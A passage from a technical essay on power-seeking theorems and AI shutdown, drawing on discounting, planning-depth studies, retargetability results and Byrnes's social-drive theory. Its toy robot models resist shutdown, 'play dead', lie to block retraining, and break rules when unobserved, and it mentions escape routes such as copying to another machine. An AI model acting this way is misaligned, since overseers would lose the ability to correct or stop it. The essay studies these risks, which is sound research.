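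Hyperbolic discounting differs from the exponential discounting in the theorems. If α is 1 per year, a reward one year away counts for half, as it would with γ = 0.5 per year. But a reward ten years away still counts for 9% under hyperbolic discounting, compared with 0.1% under exponential. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also grows without limit, so a small yearly reward that lasts forever is worth more than any single reward, however late the yearly reward starts. In that respect, a hyperbolic discounter who seems impatient about next year can resemble an agent with γ = 1.

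Hyperbolic discounters also change their minds. If nothing unexpected happens, an agent with a constant γ will still prefer the plan it judged best the day before. A hyperbolic robot might agree on Monday to be shut down on Friday, then want to delay the shutdown by an evening when Friday comes. The theorems assume a constant γ, so they don't cover such a robot.

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence, from 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants chose between receiving about 10% of their country's typical monthly household income now and receiving 10% more than that amount in a year. In the United States, this meant $500 now or $550 in a year. Those who took the money now were then offered $600 later, and then $750. Those who chose to wait were offered $510, and then $505. Other questions covered larger sums,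 paying money instead of receiving it, and delays of up to two years.

Ruggeri and colleagues scored each person from 0 (always preferring later gains and earlier payments) to 19 (always preferring earlier gains and later payments). The average was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation in scores. People discounted more in places with high inflation or inequality, which makes sense if promises about the future are less reliable there. Participants also showed several inconsistencies, including the Friday problem, which economists call present bias. The most common inconsistency, shown by 40% of participants, was discounting gains more than losses. If a learner shared this trait and treated shutdown as a loss, a distant shutdown might matter to it more than its discounting of distant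 rewards would suggest.

These choices were hypothetical, though the study cites evidence that such answers resemble real decisions. Their focus on money is a bigger problem for our purposes. *Reward Bases*, a 2024 paper that models how the brain learns about several kinds of reward, notes that people discount money much more slowly than food or water, and suggests that each kind of reward could have its own γ. A social learner might therefore be patient about money and impatient about praise.

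If we take the money figures at face value anyway, people look patient. Someone who is indifferent between $500 now and $750 in a year has a discount rate of about 0.67 per year, or about 0.999 per day. That is far above the threshold of 0.97 for a place 100 days away. If each step is a year instead of a day, though, the same person passes the threshold only for places they can reach within three years. We can't tell from human data whether the learner is patient enough until someone decides how much reward a shutdown is worth.

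### How many steps people plan

A person can care about the distant future and still be bad at working out how to influence it. Researchers measure this skill as planning depth, usually in games.

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a version of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four squares by nine. They fitted a computer model of search to each player's moves and estimated how far ahead that player was looking. The best fit was usually four to six moves, counting both players' moves. Thirty people who practised over five sessions gained about a quarter of a move per session, and 1,000 users of a mobile app also planned more deeply as they played more.

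These figures are probably too high as estimates of how far ahead players make definite plans. In the fitted model, the first few moves are concrete and the later ones are loose. The model also often keeps searching after it has effectively made its decision, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. Players' own accounts and some earlier studies also suggest lower numbers.

Beginners look less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play 1,808 matches of games that were almost all new to them. A model that looked one move ahead, and scored moves only by whether they helped the player or blocked the opponent, predicted people's choices better than a model that searched about five moves deep. Deeper versions predicted choices about as well late in a game, when fewer moves were left to consider.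 A first attempt to resist shutdown would be similarly unfamiliar, although a person with a strong motive might think harder about it than about a board game.

The number of steps in a plan doesn't determine how long it takes. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a puzzle in which people traced a path through a grid to collect gems. The researchers measured planning depth as the number of gems a person planned to collect, regardless of how many squares lay between them. Similarly, the plan "qualify as a doctor, pay off the loans, open a practice" has three steps but takes about twenty years.

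### Whether short foresight protects people

A learner that plans only a few steps ahead can still pursue power for its long-term benefits, because its plans can end in states that it already knows are valuable.

In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (2016), Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues tested this with 30 people. Each trial began with a choice that usually led to one of two middle states, and a second choice there usually led to one of four final states. Only one final state held a reward at any time, and the reward stayed there for a few trials before moving. After finding it, someone who planned all the way would plan a route back to that final state. Someone who planned one step and then relied on learned values would aim for the middle state they had just passed through, even if an unlikely transition had led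 to the reward.

People in the experiment combined planning with learned values. The 15 who had only 0.7 seconds to respond relied more on the short plan than the 15 who had two seconds. No reward came until the end, so a short plan with no learned values would have made the first choices look equally worthless, but people still preferred some to others. This is good evidence that people combine the two, although the experiment was small and each trial lasted only seconds.

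Accurate learned values can make up completely for shallow planning. Suppose the household robot looks only one step ahead, to the stairs, which have no reward of their own. If it has often gone on from there to the kitchen, it will have learned that being on the stairs is worth 9 at γ = 0.9. Refusal is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the same as it was to the robot that planned infinitely far ahead.

The brain has a mechanism that could produce such values. In *temporal difference learning*, the learner compares its estimate from a moment ago of how good things are with its current estimate plus any reward it has just received, then corrects the earlier estimate. With repetition, value spreads back from a reward to the events that usually come before it. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that a dopamine circuit performs this comparison with a γ below 1, so value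 fades as it spreads back. If γ were 0.9 per second, a reward one minute away would lose 99.8% of its value. This mechanism alone is therefore unlikely to explain how anyone spends ten years training as a surgeon. People do make such plans, probably because imagining the result or working towards it feels good now, but how the brain does this over decades is much less certain.

The robot learned what the stairs are worth by going there many times. It has never escaped to another computer or locked its owner out of the controls, so experience can't have given these states accurate values. Shallow planning therefore gives some protection against long schemes that are entirely new to the learner, but little against ways of gaining influence that it has practised. It may also give little protection if the learner can read about a scheme, or can infer in one step from "I control the power supply"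 that "nobody can switch me off".

Impatience differs from shallow planning, and it doesn't reliably make an agent obedient. A child who refuses to go to bed isn't protecting its long-term options. Suppose refusing to shut down gives the robot a reward of 1 for one step and nothing afterwards, while the off state gives 0.6 at every step. The robot should refuse if its discount factor γ is below 0.4 and comply if it is above.

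Impatience also weakens the reason to keep people's trust. Suppose that defying the owner tonight brings the robot a reward of 1 tomorrow, but the lost trust reduces its reward by 0.2 on each day after that. Valued as of tomorrow, the total loss is 0.2 × γ/(1 − γ), so obeying is better for the robot only if γ is above about 0.83. Lowering γ therefore reduces both the value of lasting power and the loss from destroying a good relationship. Which effect is larger depends on how much the robot needs its owner.

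A brain-like AI might also look much further ahead than people do. It needn't age, and it might expect backups of itself to run for centuries. It could have a better memory and more time to search through plans, and companies would have commercial reasons to have it manage long projects. These are conjectures about a machine that nobody has built. Designers could choose a low γ for its learning algorithm, which would limit how far back a reward could directly reinforce behavior. But people's dopamine circuits also discount, and people still save for retirement. Nobody knows whether a low γ would keep such a learner's goals short-term once it could think about the distant future and find the thought rewarding.

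## Agents that do not optimize

The theorems about optimal policies and learned goals assume that an agent always makes the best available choice by some standard. People don't, and a brain-like learner wouldn't either. In an online exchange with Turner, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". His example was the optimal policy for humans, which would be the arrangement of neurons that is best for reproductive fitness. People with that arrangement would probably be born knowing vast amounts of information, but this doesn't help predict what real people do.

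### Whether optimal policies are a useful model

Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on an optimal policy. He said that anyone who thinks a system would be dangerous when optimal but safe in practice should have a good explanation. Ngo answered that the useful proofs don't cover the neural networks people train. He also doubted that studying the optimum was a necessary first step. He said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but could still say that the StarCraft program AlphaStar was not going to take over the world.

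Ngo then asked Turner to think about an emulated human running in a simulation of the environment in which our ancestors evolved. He asked whether the emulated human is safe, how to make it safer, and what happens if you keep selecting for intelligence. He thought theorizing about optimal policies would make these questions harder to answer. Similar questions apply to a brain-like learner with human social rewards.

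Turner defended his approach by comparing it to a physicist modeling a cow as a sphere. He argued that it is better to start with a spherical cow and then work out which differences from real cows matter than to tell everyone not to think about spherical cows. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon altogether. He compared Turner's model to a spherical cow of infinite weight, which seems to roll downhill but is actually swallowing the hill. In his view, an optimal policy is like a cheat sheet, and it looks like skill only in very simple cases.

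Turner gave his own example of the reasoning that worried Ngo. Suppose the laws of physics would give godlike power to any agent that performed a certain convoluted series of actions. Performing them would be optimal for nearly every goal, but no real agent would find them. Turner thought that avoiding shutdown was different, because people can already see that staying on helps an agent achieve most goals, and a smarter agent could see this too. He compared this to chess. He couldn't predict Garry Kasparov's opening, but he was confident that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves.

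This answers the worry about competence well, because an agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice something that people notice easily. But Ngo had also questioned what agents would want. He suggested that training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes, and that the rule-followers could earn plenty of reward without developing any convergent aims. He added that developers choose the rewards while an agent is still too weak to make long-term plans, so it might become intelligent without ever acquiring what large-scale ambition requires.

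Turner later wrote in a note on the exchange that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that failing to listen was a serious error that made his own work much less impactful. He still thinks the theorems can be used to learn something interesting about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". A planning ontology is the set of concepts an agent plans with. For the household robot, these might include "cooking with my owner's agreement" and "being in disgrace", and its internal utility function would assign each a value.

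On this reading, the theorems are about the different values an agent might attach to its own concepts. They no longer assume that the agent maximizes its innate rewards, but they still assume that it decides by comparing outcomes. Counting those outcomes requires knowing which concepts the agent uses.

### Decisions that can be redirected

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that chooses among outcomes and has adjustable parameters, such as the utility it gives to each outcome. They compare two sets of outcomes, A and B. In the household example, A contains only shutdown, and B contains everything the robot could do by staying on.

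The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation of its parameters turns every setting that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. It is *n-fold* retargetable if there are n permutations that do this and they also meet two conditions:

- Each permuted setting must be one that the procedure is allowed to have.
- Different permutations must never produce the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

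The main theorem states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit

(number of settings that favor B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favor A)

The proof works by counting. Suppose n is 3 and five settings in an orbit favor shutdown. Each of the three permutations turns these five into settings that favor staying on. A permutation never sends two settings to the same place, so each one produces five different settings. The last condition guarantees that these three groups of five don't overlap, so at least fifteen settings favor staying on.

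The proof doesn't depend on the agent choosing the best option, so it applies to agents that choose in very different ways. The table assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to shutdown and two alternatives, in each of the six possible orders.

| How the robot chooses | Orders that favor staying on | Orders that favor shutdown | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
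| At random from outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The better of two random draws | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At random from all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always shutdown | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The robot in the third row is a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any outcome that is good enough. Outcomes worth 10 and 5 both pass its threshold of 3. If shutdown is worth 10 or 5, the robot is equally likely to choose shutdown or the other acceptable outcome. If shutdown is worth 0, the robot always stays on. No order of the utilities makes this satisficer more likely to shut down than to stay on.

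The fourth row is a simple model of limited search. The robot thinks of two outcomes at random, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better. It chooses the best of the three outcomes with probability 5/9, the middle one with probability 3/9 and the worst with probability 1/9, so it favors shutdown only when shutdown is best.

The theorem applies to every robot except the one in the last row. Turner and Tadepalli call that robot's kind of procedure "stubborn" because changing its parameters never changes its choice. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that the tendency holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided that B contains n copies of A. This includes procedures that choose the option with the lowest expected utility.

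### A noisy chooser

People usually prefer better options but don't always pick them. A common model of this is the *softmax* rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

chance of choosing an outcome = e^(u/T) ÷ (the sum of e^(u/T) over all the outcomes)

Here u is the outcome's utility, and T is a "temperature" that measures how random the choice is. The robot nearly always takes the best outcome when T is close to 0, and chooses almost at random when T is very large. The next table gives the chance that the robot shuts down, again with utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

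| Utility of shutdown | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 33% |
| 0 | Under 0.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Average over all six orders | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Orders in which staying on is more likely | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

At a temperature of 20, the robot will probably stay on even if it values shutdown most, because the other two outcomes have a combined probability of 58%. The same is true at any temperature above about 10.4. The tendency to stay on therefore looks strongest when the robot's utilities have the least influence on what it does. A robot that ignores its utilities completely will also probably stay on in all six orders.

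The average chance of shutdown is a third at every temperature, because each of the three outcomes takes each utility equally often. The same is true of any rule that always picks an outcome and treats the outcomes alike apart from their utilities, so the average reflects only the number of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this, and include random choice among their examples of retargetable procedures. But a "tendency to seek power" in their sense can therefore come entirely from there being more ways to stay on than to shut down. A random chooser has this tendency without pursuing anything, which is the distinction Thorstad drew.

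A better sign of pursuit is how much the robot's behavior depends on what it stands to gain. As shutdown goes from the best outcome to the worst, the chance of choosing it falls by 99 percentage points at a temperature of 1, by 58 points at 5, and by only 17 points at 20. Another test is to lock the kitchen door. A robot pursuing the kitchen would look for a key, whereas one that had picked the kitchen at random would have no reason to.

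The way the modeller divides up the outcomes also matters more when an agent is noisy. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 to a robot, the temperature is 5, and the robot sees 99 ways of staying on, each worth 0. It shuts down only 7% of the time, although it values shutdown most. If it sees a single option called "refuse", also worth 0, it shuts down 88% of the time. A robot that always took the best option would shut down in both cases. The Dreamland problem, in which adding more states changed the prediction, is therefore worse for noisy agents. To predict what such an agent will do, we need to know how it groups its options as well as what it values.

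Counting settings has another odd consequence, which a reader of the paper pointed out. Suppose a robot has three possible settings, which rank its options like this:

- comply, cook, garden
- cook, garden, comply
- garden, comply, cook

Complying beats cooking in two settings out of three, cooking beats gardening in two, and gardening beats complying in two. "Most settings favor" can therefore be circular, so we can't always treat it as a ranking of what agents tend to do. The reader suggested adding up the probabilities over an orbit, which avoids such circles, and Turner welcomed the idea. But for the softmax robot, those totals favor staying on by two to one at every temperature, a ratio that again just reflects the number of outcomes.

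All of these robots choose an outcome with some randomness but carry out their choice perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Randomness in choosing an outcome can make a robot more likely to try to stay on, but errors in carrying out that choice make it less likely to succeed. If resisting shutdown takes ten steps and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds only 35% of the time.

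### Learning to leave the first room

Real agents have to learn what is worth doing. Turner and Tadepalli's simplest model of this is a *bandit* problem, in which a learner tries several actions and finds out how much reward each one gives. Their learner has five actions and 100 trials. It usually takes the action that has worked best so far, but with a small probability ε it tries one of the other four. After training, it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

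Each action always gives the same reward, so the learner only has to try the best action once. The chance that it never tries it is at most (1 − ε/4)^100. If ε is 0.1, the learner ends up with the best action at least 92% of the time. Moving the highest reward to another action therefore nearly always changes what it learns. If one action is in A and the other four are in B, at least four times as many reward settings lead the learner to favor B as to favor A.

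The five actions (up, down, left, right and jump) come from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player climbs around a temple, avoids traps and collects treasure. Suppose that the player will die unless it first goes down a ladder. If we permute the rewards for actions, most settings favor another action, so the player tends to die. If we instead permute the rewards for where the player ends up, most settings favor going down, because a living player can reach more places. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful.

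They then ask whether a player would leave the first room within 1,000 steps. Far more screens are reachable outside it, so a perfect planner would leave under the great majority of ways of rewarding the final screen. The majority is smaller if the reward depends on what the player is carrying. The first room contains only a key, while the rest of the level also contains swords, torches and amulets. Swapping the reward for keys with the reward for any of these three items gives three suitable permutations, so the guaranteed ratio of leaving to staying is three to one. Adding thousands of screens doesn't increase this ratio if the player carries the same things in all of them.

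A learning algorithm also has to find the way out. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any of these rewards. It never finds a sword, so no reward for swords, however large, can affect what it learns. Designers can't redirect it out of the room, so the theorem doesn't apply. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would reach a sword, and swapping the rewards for keys and swords would be enough to send it there. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that solved the game, explores much better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be redirectable across the whole level.

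Turner and Tadepalli reason from what was already known about each algorithm, and didn't run the algorithms with permuted rewards. They call this part of the analysis semi-formal. But it supports a plausible explanation for why simple agents don't resist shutdown. These agents may be unable to find or carry out the necessary plan, even if their rewards would favor it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks.

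### Whether a brain-like learner is retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli compare training an AI to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably reinforce different activities and so change the person's priorities. A brain-like learner is retargetable in this everyday sense. If a programmer rewards it for a growing bank balance instead of for approval, it will learn to want different things.

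The theorem requires more than that a learner's rewards affect its behavior. Suppose a learner has three innate drives, sympathy, approval and curiosity, and the programmer can give them the weights 3, 2 and 1 in any order. Suppose also that the learner grows up to accept shutdown if sympathy or approval has the largest weight, and to resist if curiosity does. Its rewards then strongly affect what it does, but four of the six orders lead it to accept shutdown. No permutation can turn all four into orders that lead it to resist, because there are only two of those. The majority in this example depends on how many of the drives involve other people, not on how many futures are open to the learner, so adding drives for food, novelty and comfort could reverse the result.

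We could instead permute the values that the adult learner has acquired. This is the reading of the theorems that Turner still finds interesting, and it suits a learner that plans. Swapping the value it places on being off with the value it places on cooking would immediately change its plans. But its values depend on shared concepts such as trust, so many of these swaps would produce an agent that no upbringing could. Those swaps break the condition that the procedure must be allowed to have the permuted settings.

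The remaining possibility is to leave the learner alone and change which outcomes are rewarding. Suppose the household robot has learned that the kitchen is worth 1 and the garden 0.2, and we swap the two rewards overnight. A robot that plans with an accurate model, and knows about the swap, will go to the garden the next morning. A robot that relies on habit will still go to the kitchen. If each visit closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and the new reward, its estimate for the kitchen falls from 1 to 0.92, then to about 0.85, and gradually approaches 0.2. It never drops below the robot's estimate for the garden, which is still 0.2, so the robot will never find out that the garden is now better unless it sometimes tries things at random or someone tells it about the change.

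People can change their plans after a single piece of news, but they can also keep doing something for years after it stops being worthwhile. So a brain-like learner is probably retargetable when it stops to think and much less so when it acts from habit.

Limited search has a similar effect, because a learner can't choose a plan it never thinks of. Turner has suggested applying the theorems only to the plans an agent knows how to carry out. If the plans it knows for gaining power include copies of the plans it knows that don't gain power, the argument still works. This is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on what the learner has learned. The argument may fail for a robot that knows fifty ways to be helpful and one clumsy way to resist shutdown.

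The theorem also depends on how likely each plan is to come to mind. It covers the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of its options. Turner and Tadepalli's proof assumes that the quantilizer is equally likely to consider every option. They conjecture that, when a larger set of options is compared with a smaller one, the result still holds if each option in the larger set is at least as likely to come up as any in the smaller. A learner that has complied with hundreds of requests will probably think of complying first, so it wouldn't meet even this looser condition.

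More thinking can weaken this protection. Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that a procedure that gets closer to a retargetable one the longer it runs will show the same tendency after some finite time. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the household robot ignores everything beyond the last step it considers.

| Steps considered | Value of switching off | Value of going to the kitchen | Choice |
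|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0 | Switch off |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.81 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.54 | Refuse |
| No limit | 5.4 | 8.1 | Refuse |

In this small world, three steps of thought are enough to reach the same decision as unlimited thought. Real decisions are harder, but the robot only needs to find a plan that is better than complying, not the best one.

An agent can also decide when thinking is worth the effort. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) cites research by Lieder and Griffiths on people as "resource-rational" agents, which make the best decisions they can with limited time, energy and information. Suppose that working out whether to comply takes a learner 1 unit of effort. If it expects to gain at most 0.3 by avoiding a nightly shutdown, it should comply from habit. If it might gain 50 by avoiding a permanent one, it should think carefully. Such a learner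 would be most predictable when the stakes were low, and years of routine compliance would reveal little about what it would do when they were high.

Learned rules could be more durable, because an agent can apply a rule such as "switch off when asked" without comparing outcomes. Ngo thought training might produce rules of this sort. Suppose the robot follows this rule with probability r, and otherwise chooses whichever of the three outcomes has the highest utility. It always shuts down when shutdown is worth 10, and shuts down with probability r when shutdown is worth 5 or 0.

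| Chance of following the rule | Orders in which staying on is more likely | Average chance of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 of 6 | 33% |
| 40% | 4 of 6 | 60% |
| 60% | 0 of 6 | 73% |
| 100% | 0 of 6 | 100% |

In the second row, most orders favor staying on, but the robot shuts down 60% of the time on average. The theorem's count stays the same until the chance of following the rule reaches one half, and then it reverses completely. The count is therefore a poor guide to the behavior of a learner that partly follows rules, even if every order of utilities is equally likely.

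The learner acquires this rule in training, and with different innate rewards or different people around it, it might have learned to ignore requests. Training as a whole can therefore be retargetable even when it produces a stubborn adult, but predictions about that adult should rest on its stubbornness. The rule also leaves the robot free to stop people from making requests, as the robot that hid the broken plates did, and a better planner will find more ways around the rule like this.

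So if we keep selecting for intelligence, as Ngo imagined, limited search will probably offer less protection. Habits will matter less whenever the learner has time and a reason to think. Whether it keeps its rules once it is clever enough to get around them depends on whether it still cares about them, and none of these theorems covers that.

### Agents close to one that accepts shutdown

A learner that makes small mistakes doesn't have to resist shutdown. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) start with a world in which good policies lead to shutdown and ask what happens if that world changes slightly. They choose a set of *safe states*, such as being off, that the agent can't leave once it enters. They call a policy ε-optimal if, from every state, its total reward falls short of the best possible by less than ε.

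Suppose a robot can switch off or wait at each step. Being off is worth 1 per step, waiting is worth 0, and γ is 0.5. Switching off immediately has a value of 1, while a robot that waits with probability p at every step gets (1 − p)/(1 − 0.5p). If that is less than 0.1 below the optimum, p must be below about 0.18, so the robot switches off within about 1.2 steps on average. A nearly optimal agent in this world therefore can't put off shutdown for long.

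Gunter and colleagues prove that this kind of safety still holds after small changes to the world. Suppose that in the original world, every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state within N steps on average, wherever it starts. Then in any sufficiently similar world, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches one within N + 1 steps on average. Two worlds are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other, where the same actions give similar rewards and lead to similar states.

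The theorem also requires that no other state in the new world closely resemble a safe one. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the robot's off switch with one that puts it on standby. On standby, the robot does almost nothing, but at each step it can choose to have a tiny chance of waking up. The new world is almost identical to the old one, yet a nearly optimal robot may now never switch off. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and compare it to behavior that researchers have seen in simulated organisms.

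They also list several limits. The permitted change may be too small to be useful, and an agent that eventually shuts down may first resist for a while and do harm. If every action carried a one-in-a-million chance of accidental shutdown, the agent would shut down within a million steps on average, which would satisfy the definition but would not be reassuring. The theorem also assumes that we know the reward function the agent is nearly optimal for, so it gives no guarantee if the agent has learned a different goal.

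When shutdown is worth 10, a softmax robot with a temperature of 1 shuts down 99% of the time and loses only about 0.03 by choosing noisily. One with a temperature of 20 usually stays on and loses about 4.2. A guarantee about nearly optimal agents could cover the first robot, because its loss is small, but not the second. People are probably closer to the first robot in familiar situations and to the second in confusing ones.

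Another result from Gunter and colleagues does not assume rewards or near-optimal choice. It concerns a fixed policy whose behavior changes gradually as its inputs change, and is intended for language models. If such a policy very probably shuts down in one setting, the result bounds how quickly that probability can fall as the setting changes. These assumptions fit a learner of limited rationality better, provided it has stopped learning.

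A brain-like learner keeps learning. Gunter and colleagues point out that we can treat an agent's memory as part of its state, so that even a learning agent counts as having a fixed policy. But each new memory then moves the agent to a new state, and the guarantee covers only states close to those where it has been tested. A household robot that has switched off every night for a year is probably in much the same state the next night. If it has since learned how to copy itself to another machine, it may be too far from any tested state for the guarantee to apply.

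## What rewards for sympathy and approval change

Rewards for sympathy and approval could give a learner a reason to keep its rules even once it is clever enough to get around them. In the household models, these rewards were numbers attached to outcomes, such as cooking with the owner's agreement. But people also find some actions unpleasant regardless of the outcome, and Byrnes has proposed how the brain could produce that feeling.

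### What triggers the rewards

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes placed the drives behind compassion, friendship and spite in the steering subsystem, the innate part of the brain. *Social drives 1* (2025) develops this idea, suggesting that a single circuit, made of a few groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces four kinds of social reward. The kind depends on whether the brain is treating the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whom that person is thinking about.

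| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good if they like the learner or what it is doing, and bad if they don't |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

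The rewards are stronger when the other person seems important, so Byrnes refers to approval from "friends and idols". For example, 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds but may deliberately ignore what 40-year-olds think. He suggests that an AI's designers could leave out spite by fixing the setting at "friend", though he worries that this might interfere with how sympathy works.

Scientists have not identified these neurons, and Byrnes calls the proposal speculative. For the question of shutdown, the anatomy matters less than the fact that a thought can trigger the reward, which is not true of most AI reward functions. In his example, the brainstem can detect a large spider in view but has no direct way to detect one behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people would soon learn to close their eyes when they saw one. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict its own innate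 reactions and that these predictions can trigger the reactions, so the thought of the hidden spider feels bad too. In the same way, it is unpleasant to believe that a faraway friend is suffering.

A learner with a reward for sympathy can still stop the unpleasant feeling without helping. Suppose a robot hears a child crying upstairs. It could comfort the child, which takes 3 units of effort, or shut the door, which takes 0.1. Both stop the feeling, so if that is the robot's only goal, it will shut the door. Byrnes describes several ways people do something similar, such as deciding that the sufferer is unimportant, is an enemy or is really doing fine. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, defends a more hopeful hypothesis, that feeling concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. A robot with this goal gains nothing by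 shutting the door. A learner with a reward for sympathy could develop either goal. Byrnes thinks that people often do help partly because of the approval reward, since it is pleasant to imagine looking compassionate.

### Imagined approval and pride

*Social drives 2* (2025) explains how approval could affect people when nobody is there. Approval Reward is strongest when a friend who is paying attention seems pleased, but people can get a fainter version at any time by imagining that friend's reaction. Byrnes guesses that many people imagine such reactions thousands of times a day without noticing. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans gets a small reward from putting on a pair, because the friends would approve if they saw. Byrnes thinks this kind of reward is often what people mean by pride.

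The reward for approval also influences which of their own desires people endorse. Someone may want both to read in bed and to go for a walk. If their friends admire the outdoors, they will tend to treat the walk as what they really want and the book as a weakness, and the reverse if their friends are bookish. Byrnes's explanation is that thinking about oneself is closely tied to thinking about how one looks to others, so friends' tastes affect which thoughts about oneself feel good.

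Ordinary reward training would probably not produce this. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes imagines a trainer who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following the rules, and a robot that wants this could still break them in private. The trainer can reward only what he sees, but Approval Reward responds to thoughts, including a plan to deceive someone, so the discomfort can begin before anyone else could notice anything.

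One reader compared this idea to Adam Smith's view that people want to be praiseworthy and not just praised. Another complained that it could explain almost anything. Byrnes had written that people who save up for a car usually get their reward along the way, from pride in the plan. The second reader thought other drives explained this better, and could not see what the theory predicted that its rivals didn't. This is a fair complaint. Byrnes told someone else that approval is only one of dozens of innate drives, but that doesn't help us separate its effects from those of the others.

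### Preferences about conduct

The power-seeking theorems count the futures that an agent can reach and don't separately account for how it gets there. A person who refuses to read a friend's diary usually just doesn't want to be doing it, and isn't comparing the futures in which they have and haven't read it. Byrnes calls preferences about how the future turns out consequentialist. He thinks that an agent can avoid the usual convergent aims if it combines these with preferences like the one about the diary.

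Adding memory to the states would make conduct part of the outcome, so the theorems would apply again. But many of the swapped rewards would be ones that no upbringing could give a robot. It is more informative to keep the preference about conduct fixed and vary only the value of the outcomes.

Suppose a robot with γ = 0.9 can switch off, which is worth 0 to it, or stay on and choose among several ways of life. Each way of life gives a random reward between 0 and 1 at every step, starting now, so it is worth up to 10 in total. Refusing to switch off also gives the robot a one-time negative reward, because refusing is unpleasant in itself. The table gives the chance that the robot refuses.

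| Cost of refusing | 1 way of life | 10 ways of life | 100 ways of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 9 | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the unpleasantness of refusing is 9, the robot usually complies when it has a single alternative, but among 100 alternatives at least one is almost certainly good enough to justify refusing. If the unpleasantness is 11, no future can outweigh it, so the number of alternatives doesn't matter. A preference about conduct therefore makes that number irrelevant only if it is stronger than anything the robot could gain. A more patient robot can gain more, so the preference must be stronger. At γ = 0.99, a way of life can be worth 100, and a robot with ten to choose from will almost certainly refuse even if the unpleasantness is 11.

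It also matters whether the robot cares about how it is acting now or about the total amount of its good conduct over time. Suppose it feels pride worth 1 on each day it is honest, and it discounts future pride by a factor of 0.9 per day. Its owner plans to retrain it tomorrow so that it no longer feels this pride, and a lie today would prevent the retraining. If the robot tells the truth, it gets 1 today and nothing afterwards. If it lies, it gets nothing today and then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. A robot that wants as much pride as possible over its lifetime will therefore lie to protect its future honesty, while one that doesn't want to be lying now will tell the truth.

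Both robots get the same rewards, so this is another case where the goal a learner develops matters more than its reward function. Byrnes expects Approval Reward to produce both kinds of goal. Pride in what one is doing now gives little reason to protect one's present desires, but wanting to impress a real person next year gives more, because that goal is about the future. He thinks the first kind helps explain why people are fairly relaxed about their values changing as they grow older, since people who admire open-mindedness will want to be open to change themselves. Gallow's model and most arguments for convergence suggest instead that an agent should resist such changes.

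### Who notices

How approval affects a decision about shutdown depends on who is watching. Suppose an owner asks a robot with discount factor γ = 0.9 to switch off for good. Agreeing brings approval worth 5 now and nothing afterwards. Carrying on brings a reward of 1 at every step, starting now, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the robot resists.

If people's disapproval of the robot's refusal lowers its reward by 0.6 at every step, carrying on is worth only 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4, and the robot accepts. But if disapproval lowers the reward only when others notice, and they notice half the time, the average reduction is 0.3 per step.

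| Who disapproves after a refusal | Average reward per step | Value of carrying on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 10 | Resist |
| Other people, all the time | 0.4 | 4 | Accept |
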